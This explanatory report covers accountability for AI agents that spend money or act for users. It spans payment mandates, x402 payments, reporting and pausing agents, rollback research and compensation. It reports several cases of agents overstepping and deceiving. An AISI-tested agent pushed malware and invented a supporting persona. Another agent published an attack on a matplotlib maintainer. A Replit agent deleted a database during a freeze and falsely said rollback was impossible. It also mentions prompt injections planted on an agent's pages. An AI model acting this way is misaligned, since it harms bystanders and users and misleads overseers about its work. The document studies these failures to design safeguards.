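Suppose the $380 room is refundable, but Ana finds a nicer one after the cancellation deadline. The mandates prove that she got what she asked for. The EU and UK give consumers 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases, but not from hotel bookings for specific dates. A chargeback would be appropriate only if the hotel had misdescribed the room or failed to provide it. In the UK, if the room cost more than £100 and she had paid the hotel directly by credit card, she could also claim against the card company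 for the hotel's breach of contract or misrepresentation.

### Stablecoin payments over x402

All these disputes assume that somebody other than the hotel can return the money. That assumption fails for x402, a protocol that Coinbase launched in 2025 for payments over the web. It mostly uses stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. A payment works like this:

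1. The agent requests a page or service.
2. The server replies with the code 402, which means "payment required", and states the price and where to send it.
3. The agent signs a transfer and repeats the request.
4. The server, or a company working for it, checks the transfer and submits it to a blockchain. The server then provides what the agent asked for.

This suits very small purchases between programs. If an agent pays one cent for a page of hotel reviews, a dispute would cost far more than the payment. For a $640 room, it's much worse than a card, because Ana's bank can't reverse the transfer once the blockchain has recorded it, and x402 has no chargebacks. Ana would get her money back only if the hotel returned it voluntarily or a court ordered it to. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they don't offer this as a service to guests who have a dispute with a hotel.

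AP2 can work with x402, and its developers provide an example of an x402 purchase made without the user present. A wallet could therefore check Ana's $400 limit before it signs a transfer. That check is much more important with x402, because a mandate that proves the mistake afterwards doesn't bring the money back. An escrow service could hold the payment until Ana arrived, but she would lose some of the speed and low cost that make x402 attractive.

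Legal protection is less certain too. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying Regulation E more widely to new kinds of digital payment, including stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

### Evidence does not decide who pays

AP2's developers say the mandates give payment networks evidence they can use to establish liability. The mandates don't set the liability rules, and dispute handling is out of scope for version 0.2.

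In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that this leaves out the hardest cases. She imagines an agent that plans a $5,000 family holiday but books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered, so even a perfect set of signatures would show only that nobody broke the payment rules. Wagman wrote in late November that there is no rule for whether the user, the agent's provider, the merchant or a payment company should bear such a loss.

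The records of a purchase can all be accurate without linking the charge to the user's instruction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it, using access that the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. The retailer would have refused the order if it had required a mandate, so this is partly a problem of adoption.

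A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving delegation. Fortune points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that connects different companies' systems.

People in the industry disagree about who should pay, or don't know. TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* reports that Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, considers it unclear who must fix a purchase that an agent hallucinated. A New York enforcement attorney quoted in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, has published a paper on possible gaps in payment and lending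 laws but doesn't call for immediate regulation.

Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Card networks did something similar when they introduced chips. They made whichever side hadn't adopted chips, the shop or the bank, bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave both a strong reason to upgrade.

Her test gives sensible answers in Ana's case. The company that skipped the check should pay for the $640 room, because comparing two numbers takes almost no effort. The operator should usually pay for the $390 room, because only its software could have turned Ana's words into a condition that others could check. Ana should pay if she simply regrets a booking. Otherwise, people could use agents to book several hotels and cancel the ones they liked least at somebody else's expense. The test is harder to apply to a vague instruction, such as "somewhere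 nice", where both Ana and the operator could have done better.

For now, OpenAI makes users approve each purchase. This should prevent many mistakes, but it also makes it harder for Ana to deny that she authorised a purchase. OpenAI's wallet preserves existing card protections for "eligible disputes", such as those over a defective item, and leaves returns to the merchant. If Ana approves the $390 room without noticing the cancellation terms, those protections probably won't help her.

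This arrangement may not last. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control. Wagman expects approval of each purchase to disappear, because an agent that always has to ask does little more than speed up checkout. Card networks could then write a separate liability rule for agents' purchases, but they would first need a way to identify those purchases. EMVCo is still considering whether to standardise a marker for them.

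## Reporting a misbehaving agent and getting it stopped

A mandate limits what an agent can spend, but it doesn't help an outsider if the agent harms them without buying anything. In two cases in 2026, agents targeted people who work on free software, and neither target knew who was running the agent.

### The AISI test and the matplotlib agent

In late July, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed malware in a proposed change to a networking program on GitHub, a site where developers share code. He posted a warning on the project's page. The account that proposed the change insisted it was harmless, and a second account, supposedly a German engineer's, agreed. Reuters (2026) reports that Demir began to doubt himself but stood by his warning after checking his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The project's owner rejected the change.

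Both accounts belonged to an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing. The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Demir thought he was arguing with a human. He could warn the project's owner or complain to GitHub, but he had no way of knowing to contact AISI.

Demir's warning had protected the project but had not stopped the agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents' activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, ending when AISI's own security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with.

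AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents take such actions.

The other case began in February, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed a code change that an agent had proposed. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh could see the agent's GitHub account and blog, and could tell that it used OpenClaw, free software for running personal agents, but he couldn't see who owned the agent.

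In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that nobody had claimed the agent and that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took its side. He later asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He also worked out from GitHub's records that the agent had published the post 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (2026), the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. The operator said their only response when the agent reported the negative reaction was "you should act more professional". The agent stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

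Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, making its internal files unrecoverable. This makes it much harder to check the operator's claim that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance it did, a 20% chance the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance a human was pretending to be an agent.

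### Complaint channels that already exist

People have several ways to complain online about somebody whose name they don't know, the oldest of which is the abuse mailbox. IETF's *RFC 2142*, a 1997 convention, reserves addresses such as abuse@agents.example for complaints about "inappropriate public behaviour", including complaints from people who aren't customers. In a post to a network operators' mailing list, Bellovin quoted its rule that an internet provider must support this address at its main domain, even if the customers causing trouble use more specific domains. A victim therefore needs to know only the provider's main domain.

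*RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich) defines security.txt, a small, machine-readable file on a website that explains how to report security flaws. The file must include a contact and an expiry date, which helps people notice when the details are out of date. But it is meant for reporting flaws in an organisation's own systems, not for complaining that the organisation's agent is attacking somebody.

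Neither convention sets a deadline for replying. Other channels impose stronger duties:

| Channel | What the recipient must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a domain registrar | Disrupt phishing, malware and similar abuse if the evidence is good enough | "Promptly"; 24 hours to review well-founded reports from the authorities |
| Notice to a hosting service under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) | Confirm receipt, decide, and tell the reporter the decision | No fixed number of days |
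| Report to a certificate authority | Investigate, send preliminary findings, and revoke the certificate if the rules require it | 24 hours for the findings; 24 hours or 5 days for revocation, depending on the reason |

The registrars' duties come from their contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. These duties cover a short list of technical abuses, so a registrar wouldn't have to act against an agent that makes fake hotel reservations.

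The DSA covers illegal content more generally. Anyone reporting content to a host must explain why it is illegal and where it is, and must usually give their name and email address. If the host removes the content, it must tell the user who posted it why. This procedure could apply to the post about Shambaugh if it broke a national defamation law, but it wouldn't require anyone to stop the agent.

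Certificate authorities have the clearest deadlines, but acting so quickly can cause harm. In July 2024, DigiCert discovered a mistake in its checks and told customers it would revoke more than 83,000 certificates within 24 hours. One customer obtained a court order to delay this, and DigiCert gave others extra time because sudden revocation could have interrupted critical services. Stopping a company's agents without warning could be just as disruptive.

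### From a complaint to a pause

Suppose an account at Ana's agent service makes hundreds of fake reservations on the booking site. The site needs someone to contact. If the agent signs its requests, they include the URL of its operator's key directory, which would be a sensible place to publish an abuse address. If the agent doesn't sign them, the platform or host could forward the complaint. GitHub, for example, could have emailed the owner of the account that attacked Shambaugh without revealing the owner's address. Tracing an agent without credentials should come after these options, because it takes longer and exposes more private information.

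**Evidence.** The site then sends a report that the operator's software can read. With made-up values, it might look like this:

```
report:        booking.example/5521
about:         agents.example, user hash 9c41
conduct:       214 reservations, all cancelled
when:          09:02-09:20 UTC, still continuing
evidence:      signed requests attached
asked for:     pause reservations from this user
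reporter:      booking.example (signed)
reply to:      abuse@booking.example
```

The operator can use the signatures to confirm that its own agents sent the requests, rather than rely on the site's claim, though the signatures may not cover the details of each reservation. The operator should immediately return a receipt and preserve its logs, including those of any agent whose user tries to delete it. In the matplotlib case, such logs might have shown who decided to attack Shambaugh.

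A company can prove its identity by signing a report with the key for its domain. An individual could confirm an email address or use an established account on the platform where the harm occurred. Operators should use this information only to decide how quickly to act. They should read every report, since Demir was right even though he was a student with no formal standing.

Sometimes a claim to be the agent's operator also needs checking. Shambaugh suggested that anyone who claimed to own the agent send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the account without revealing their name.

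**Triage.** Before they know what happened, staff, or software in the simplest cases, must decide whether to pause the agent. Let *p* be the probability that the report is correct, *H* the harm a pause would prevent during the investigation if the report is correct, and *C* the damage a pause would do if it is wrong. Pausing is worthwhile if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

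An operator deciding whether to act on a report should consider the cost of the pause as well as the quality of the evidence. If pausing one user's reservations would cost that user $5 and could prevent $500 of harm, the operator should do it even if the report has only a 2% chance of being correct, because the expected benefit is $10. If the operator could prevent the same harm only by pausing its whole service, at a cost of $50,000, it should not do so even if it were certain that the report was correct.

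Triage can also fail because reviewers have too much to do or are too quick to dismiss warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with the company's training environments. Automated checks flagged faulty environments faster than staff could deal with them, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false positives.

**Pausing and revoking.** The operator can start with a narrow restriction and extend it if necessary:

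1. Block the agent from one site.
2. Block one type of action, such as reservations, everywhere.
3. Pause the agent instance and any sub-agents it has hired.
4. Suspend every agent belonging to the user and revoke their credentials.
5. Stop the whole service.

An agent may be halfway through a task when the operator stops it. If it has cancelled Ana's hotel room but not yet booked a new one, she has nowhere to stay. The operator should let it finish harmless steps or hand the task to her. The operator also has to look for anything the agent has left for others. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

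The operator should tell the user what it has paused, why, and which tasks remain unfinished. It might delay this notice if the user is suspected of a crime and could destroy evidence. Notifying a user isn't enough to stop an agent, though. The matplotlib agent's operator, who was also its user, knew about the attack and kept the agent running.

A person should be able to appeal to someone other than the original reviewer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that after GitHub suspended one account in the AISI test, the agent itself appealed to get it back. An agent can help write an appeal, but the service should confirm that an identifiable person or company is making it. If the operator rejects the appeal, the user may need to take the case to an outside body.

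### What each company can switch off

| Party | What it can switch off | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An instance, a tool, a user's account or the entire service | Copies that a user runs elsewhere |
| Model provider | A customer's access to its models | An agent that switches to another provider or an open model |
| Host | The virtual machine or server running the agent | An agent that its owner moves to another host |
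| Platform, such as GitHub | Accounts and content on its own site | New accounts it doesn't recognise, and activity on other sites |

The matplotlib agent shows that these powers can be hard to use. It switched between models from several providers, so no one provider could see everything it was doing or reliably stop it by cutting off access. The company hosting its server could have switched it off, but Shambaugh didn't know which company that was. GitHub had the most practical power because the agent published its blog, comments and code there.

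Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. A platform can freeze the account to prevent new activity while keeping the record. It could also attach a notice to the disputed post, or hide the post and keep a copy.

None of these four can switch off an agent that runs an open model on its owner's hardware. Platforms can refuse to deal with it, and an internet provider can disconnect the owner, but the program stops only if its owner turns it off or somebody seizes or disables the machine. The four also can't recall a file that other people have downloaded or make readers forget an accusation they have read.

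Some people may have tried to stop the matplotlib agent without going through any of these companies. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's pages with prompt injections and a string that makes Claude refuse to continue. The commenter suspected that this was why chatbots kept refusing when Shambaugh asked them to research the case. Planted text is a bad substitute for a shutdown channel because it can affect any agent that reads it.

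### False reports and attacks on rivals

If agents were easy to stop, it would also be easy to harm a competitor with a false report. A hotel could report a travel agent's software as malicious just before a holiday weekend, or a scammer could report the people warning others about a scam. The AISI agent invented a second person to support its side of an argument, and another agent could just as easily invent a dozen complainants.

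Copyright complaints show that this risk is real. In 2023, Google sued two people, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to file false copyright claims against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to the pair's competitors. Automated complaints can also be wrong without anyone lying. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) found that nearly 30% of the automated copyright requests it sampled were of questionable validity.

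Graded pauses limit what a false report can achieve. One unverified complaint might briefly block an agent from the complainant's own site, which the complainant could do anyway. The operator would want signed evidence or similar reports from unrelated victims before stopping the agent elsewhere. Temporary pauses should end automatically if nobody reviews them in time. But a rival could send a new report every time a pause ended, so the operator also needs to track who is reporting what.

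Authenticated reporters would make this tracking easier. Under the DSA, platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise and independence. A similar status could help operators process reports from banks or security teams. It could also leave people like Demir worse off if staff spent all their time on trusted reports. Operators should therefore reserve some staff time for reports from strangers, especially reports of ongoing harm.

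Penalties are useful against people who persistently abuse the reporting system. The DSA requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits obviously unfounded notices, then temporarily stop processing their notices. US copyright law lets victims sue people who knowingly make false claims, but it is difficult to prove what a reporter knew. Requiring a deposit from every reporter would discourage spam, but it would also discourage honest victims. A better rule would require one only from accounts that have already sent several bad reports.

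### Agents as reporters and circuit breakers

Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could also report incidents. A booking site's agent could notice a pattern of fake reservations and send a report within seconds, with the signed requests attached. Email providers have exchanged automated spam complaints in a standard format for years. AI can also help human reporters, as Demir's experience shows.

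Agents' reports deserve less weight when they are not independent. If 1,000 instances of one model misread the same harmless message, the operator receives 1,000 reports but has little more evidence than one report would provide. Prompt injection could also cause an agent to accuse somebody falsely. Operators should count how many independent organisations have sent reports, and check the attached evidence instead of relying on the agent's description.

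This matters most for circuit breakers, which stop many agents at once when something unusual happens. Stock exchanges use the same idea. US exchanges generally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they stop trading for the rest of the day.

An operator could set a threshold for reports in the same way. Suppose it normally receives two credible reports an hour about one type of action. If the reports arrive independently, an hour with ten or more will occur only about once in 21,500 hours, or roughly every two and a half years. Ten reports in an hour would therefore be a good reason to pause that action for every instance while staff investigate. The calculation fails if one person can send all ten, or if a news story prompts many people to report old incidents.

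Badly chosen thresholds can cause trouble. In January 2016, China introduced a market circuit breaker that closed trading for the day after a 7% fall. It did so twice in four days, and regulators suspended the system. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Agents that learned a pause was near could similarly rush to finish their purchases. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping its exact thresholds private, though customers should know that pauses are possible.

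AISI used a manual circuit breaker in July. SC Media reports that AISI suspended access throughout the organisation to four models, including two that Reuters and AISI do not connect to the unsanctioned actions. That was reasonable for a research body that could postpone its tests, but a hospital or payment company would need a narrower suspension and another way to do essential work.

Anthropic has since built an automatic system for reporting and stopping misbehaving agents in its own tests. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is faster than waiting for complaints, but it detects only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers expected.

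Operators also need rules for restarting stopped agents. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them only with new safeguards, such as checks that each test environment was sealed. An operator could likewise restart a small share of its agents first, compare their behaviour with normal levels, and restart the rest gradually.

### What operators and laws offered in 2026

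Victims' most practical option is still to complain to the platform where the harm happened. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts in Demir's case under its policies on deception and hacking. Its terms require a human to set up and take responsibility for any account used by automated software, but that person doesn't have to identify themselves publicly.

The safeguards that AISI and Anthropic announced after the summer mostly help the organisation running an agent to notice misbehaviour itself. Both want monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. A companion proposal to Web Bot Auth would help outsiders a little more by letting operators publish contact details alongside their keys, though operators might not reply.

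New AI laws mainly require companies to report serious incidents to governments. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large AI developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state must also create a way for the public to report such incidents. But the definition mainly covers catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries, so an attack on a maintainer's reputation would not qualify.

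In the EU, a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for initial reports, depending on the harm. The AI Act provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure on high-risk systems. The people overseeing the system control that button, and the law gives victims no right to have it pressed.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, say that governance mechanisms for agents are only beginning to emerge. They list interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents and call for research on shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents.

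For now, the DSA comes closest to giving victims a right to a response, because a host must decide on their notice and tell them the result. But it applies to illegal content, not to the agent that produced it. If a host had removed the post about Shambaugh under these rules, the agent could have kept running and published another one elsewhere.

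## Reversing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent leaves its bookings, emails and file changes in place. Undoing them can mean restoring an earlier state or taking a compensating action. For example, a hotel whose agent has overwritten the price list can restore last night's copy, and one whose agent has ordered too many towels can cancel the order.

The side effects differ. Loading last night's price list also erases any correct changes staff made this morning. Cancelling the towel order doesn't affect other orders, but the supplier may charge a fee.

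Some actions can't be undone either way, so the hotel may also want to limit the damage in advance. For example, it could let the agent read emails but not send them. This is dependable, but it also stops the agent from sending useful emails.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Restore a saved version | Copies that the agent sent elsewhere |
| Writing to a database | Cancel the change before it becomes final, or restore a backup | Decisions that people made using the wrong data |
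| Sending an email | Cancel it during a short delay before it goes out; after that, only send a correction | Whatever the recipient learned from it |
| Posting publicly | Delete the post | Screenshots and readers' impressions |
| Signing a contract or booking a room | Cancel, if the terms or the other side allow it | Fees and missed alternatives |
| Moving something in the physical world | Move it back or repair the damage | Injuries, and anything beyond repair |

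*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions before an agent runs, according to whether they can be undone, and requiring explicit permission for those that can't. The sorting has to depend on circumstances as well as the type of action, because even a file edit is permanent if nobody saved the old version.

### GoEx

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting agents act first and having people check the results, which is often easier than checking code before it runs. This is reasonable only if people can undo a mistake or know how bad it could be. Their system, GoEx, is a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions.

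When an agent sends a request to an online service, GoEx looks in a table for the request that reverses it. If the table has no entry, GoEx has a language model write the reversing request and records whether it works. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get each new reversal wrong once. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

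GoEx has two methods for undoing changes to databases and files. In "reversal", the model writes an operation that should undo the change, and GoEx tests it on a small imitation of the real data. In "versioning", GoEx keeps a database change provisional until the user accepts it, and saves each version of a file with Git, a common tool for tracking changes. Versioning is more reliable, but other people may have to wait while a database change is provisional.

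GoEx can't recall a sent email, so it limits which accounts the agent can use. A request to send a Slack message gives the agent access to the user's Slack account but not their bank account. GoEx chooses the accounts by searching the request for the name of the service. This method is crude, but developers can substitute a better one.

Patil and colleagues did not measure how often GoEx's reversals succeed. Rollback is still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could undo outside effects such as payments.

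### Snapshots

A snapshot saves the agent's files, and sometimes its running programs, so that the operator can return to that point. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that snapshots added 14.5% overhead, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a faster method that tracks changes instead of copying everything. On coding tasks where the agent often backtracked, this method cut the share of time spent saving and restoring from 39–51% to 1–2%. The time snapshots take is therefore no longer a good reason to let a coding agent work without them.

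But a snapshot of the agent's computer can't restore anything outside it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always rewind an agent's memory, but can undo only some of its effects on the world. Rewinding just the memory can be dangerous, because an agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research on five agent frameworks that demonstrated such a double payment.

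### Compensating actions and delayed emails

Compensation can work on outside services, but the software needs information on how to reverse each action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car. RAC logs every action. If retrying fails and it can't find an alternative, it works backwards through the log, cancelling the hotel and then the flight.

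Service developers can use MCP to state, for example, that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight". If they haven't, RAC uses a list from the agent's developer or queries a language model. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery by a language model, in both time and the amount of text processed.

If RAC can't find a compensating action, though, it treats the original action as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because sending an email, for example, has no compensating action but can do a lot of harm.

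*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles emails more carefully. Its system also cancels reservations when a trip falls through, but it holds the confirmation email until everything else has succeeded. Meanwhile, it tells the agent that the email is queued.

One test of Atomix used simulated customer service tasks for a shop and made each tool call fail with 30% probability. In another, agents tried to send 500 emails as part of jobs that were later abandoned, so none of the emails should have gone out.

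| Method | Tasks completed cleanly | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0% |
| Replaying from a checkpoint | 53% | 40% |
| Compensation alone | 0–7% | 80% |
| No protection | 0–7% | 100% |

Atomix did not clearly recover better than a checkpoint, since the top two results in the middle column are 17 and 16 tasks out of 30. Its advantage was in holding back emails, which depended on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the emails, 60% of the invalid ones went out. Atomix itself added only microseconds to each call.

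*Cordon* (2026) draws the same boundary. It offers true rollback only for local data, and delays outside actions until it has checked them.

### Actions with an unknown result

An agent may be unable to tell whether an action went through. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost and the software simply retried, they recovered in 21% of the trials they could otherwise complete.

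The solution depends mostly on the service. An agent can attach a reference called an idempotency key to each request, and a service that recognises the key will carry out a repeated request only once. Adding keys raised recovery to 33%, because most of the simulated services ignored them. When every service recognised the keys, recovery rose to 97%. Sah and colleagues tested only 12 workflows, but the difference is large enough that any service accepting payments from agents could sensibly be required to recognise the keys.

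Keys don't help much if a change with several steps fails halfway. In the four workflows where the researchers tested this, retrying never worked, with or without keys. Software that first checked what had already happened recovered 26% of the time, and all of those recoveries were in one workflow.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr reports that the database contained 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

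Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it could still delete the live data because Replit used one database for both development and the live app. The Stack questions whether such a new project was a "production" system, meaning one in live use.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his later post saying that the rollback had worked. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. Users should get recovery instructions from the service's documentation or staff, not from the agent that caused the damage.

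Recovery was possible because Replit kept the database's history. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says each checkpoint acted as a branch of the database. A branch shares unchanged data with the original, so creating one is quick. Neon typically kept up to seven days of history.

The rollback restored the records, but according to Replit's documentation at the time, a rollback also discarded every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. The rollback didn't fix the cause either, and on 20 July Lemkin reported that the agent had again changed code during a freeze. If the agent had emailed the 1,206 executives, restoring the database would not have recalled the messages.

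Replit improved its rollback tools, but its most important change was to limit the damage an agent could do. It gave each app separate development and live databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default.

Users now have to restore the parts of an app separately. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that rolling back an app leaves its development database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. The live database has its own recovery tool, which according to Replit's *Data recovery* can go back 7 or 28 days, depending on the user's plan, and does not restore the app's code. Someone who restores only the database could end up with old data and newer code that can't read it.

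### When other organisations are involved

Lemkin could restore his database without asking any of the people listed in it, but undoing Ana's $640 booking requires the hotel's agreement or a way to compel it. By then, the hotel may have turned away another guest, who has booked elsewhere and won't come back if Ana's booking is cancelled.

Other agents may also have acted on the result. Perera and colleagues note that if an agent fails after sharing data, the actions of agents that used the data may no longer be valid. For example, a friend's agent might book a non-refundable taxi to Ana's hotel. Even if Ana's agent then cancelled the room successfully, the friend would still have a useless taxi booking.

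Software on the agent's side can't guarantee that several companies will all complete a deal or all cancel it. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that if an agent has to take two irreversible actions, the second may fail after the first has gone through. To prevent this, both services would have to reserve what the agent needs and wait for a final confirmation, which ordinary email servers and many web services can't do.

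Merchants may not want to let customers reverse an agent's transactions. Chan and colleagues point out that unpredictable cancellations make it harder for a shop to estimate demand, and that reviewing cancellation requests takes work. Governments can require merchants to allow reversals where the benefits are large enough, as US law does for fraudulent card charges.

The parties could also agree before they trade on the conditions for a rollback. Chan and colleagues suggest a sale that the parties must reverse if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. A fixed reversal period for bookings made through an agent channel would be simpler. With a 30-minute period, a hotel would rarely lose another guest while the booking could still be reversed, and the hotel could include the cost in its prices.

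### How rollback can make operators careless

Suppose an operator's agents take 10,000 actions, 0.5% of them go wrong, and each error costs $200. The 50 errors cost the operator $10,000. If it catches 80% of them in time and can undo 60% of those, it undoes 24 errors and loses $5,200. But if being able to undo mistakes makes the operator careless, and errors double, it loses $10,400.

| | Errors | Errors undone | Remaining loss |
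|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | 50 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Rollback, same care | 50 | 24 | $5,200 |
| Rollback, less care | 100 | 48 | $10,400 |

With these illustrative numbers, carelessness would have to raise errors by more than 92% to cancel out the benefit. If the operator could undo fewer errors, a smaller rise would be enough.

People take less care to avoid a loss when they are protected from it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Chan and colleagues worry that rollbacks will lead developers to build weaker oversight and users to monitor their agents less, leaving whoever runs the rollback system to bear the cost.

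The danger depends on who pays for the errors. Suppose an operator spends $2,000 on the checks that keep errors at 50. If it pays for its own errors, it would keep the checks, because dropping them would add $5,200 to its losses. If users and merchants bear the losses instead, the operator can save $2,000 by dropping the checks and leave those users and merchants $5,200 worse off.

Higher losses aren't always a sign of moral hazard, though. If the checks cost $6,000, even an operator that paid for every error might reasonably drop them once it had rollback.

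Chan and colleagues suggest that customers of a rollback service could pay as they do for insurance, through a regular premium, a deductible (a fixed amount for each claim), or a co-payment (a share of the cost). With a deductible of $100 for each action undone, a careful operator in this example would pay $2,400 and a careless one $4,800. The difference is more than the $2,000 cost of the checks, so the operator would have a reason to keep the checks even if other people bore the remaining losses.

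A deductible also gives operators a reason not to look for errors, because they pay it only when they request a rollback. Basing each operator's premium on its error record, including errors that others report, would reduce this problem. A flat premium would not, since careful and careless operators would pay the same.

Wagman's test of who could have prevented the harm most cheaply applies to these charges too. A deductible might make Ana read an approval screen more carefully, but it would do little to prevent harm if planted text hijacked her agent while she slept.

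## Contesting an agent's action and obtaining compensation

Even a good rollback system leaves some losses behind, and the people involved may disagree about who should bear them. Anyone who wants compensation needs six things:

- notice of what the agent did, while there is still time to object
- a respondent, meaning a person or company that can be made to pay
- evidence that both sides can examine
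- a decision-maker who works for neither side
- a remedy that fits the harm, such as money, a correction or a restored account
- enforcement, in case the loser ignores the decision

An agent can't be the respondent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, reports that an Australian parliamentary committee made a recommendation on this on 24 November. When an agent carries out a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the committee said, the law should be able to hold that person or company accountable. This principle rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle Ana's case. It seems to make Ana accountable, because she would have been responsible for booking her own room, even though her operator's agent ignored her instructions.

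### Users, counterparties and bystanders

Ana has a contract with her agent's operator, so she can argue that the operator failed to provide its service with reasonable care. However, the contract may limit what the operator owes her and restrict where she can bring a claim.

The hotel usually has no contract with the operator, but it has one with Ana if the booking binds her. The hotel can try to hold Ana to the booking or argue that the operator misled it.

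Bystanders such as Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, have no agreement with anyone involved. They would have to rely on a law that protects everyone, such as defamation law, and they would need to know whom to sue. In the US, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make a platform reveal who owns an account. This requires a lawyer, often takes months and costs far more than many of the losses agents cause. By then the operator may have deleted the evidence, as the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh did.

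### Logs and audits

A log lists events as a system recorded them. It may show a payment, for example, without linking it to what the user wanted or approved (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*). An audit checks whether the action matched the user's wishes and the permissions in force at the time.

They propose four types of record, linked by a shared identifier. For the $640 booking, the records might contain the following:

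| Record | What it captures | Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals and refusals | "Refundable, at most $400" |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | Ana lets her agent book one room |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in what the agent may do | Permission starts at 10:00 and ends after one booking |
| Action | What took effect at the service | Room 418, $640, non-refundable |

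An auditor who compares the first row with the last can see what went wrong.

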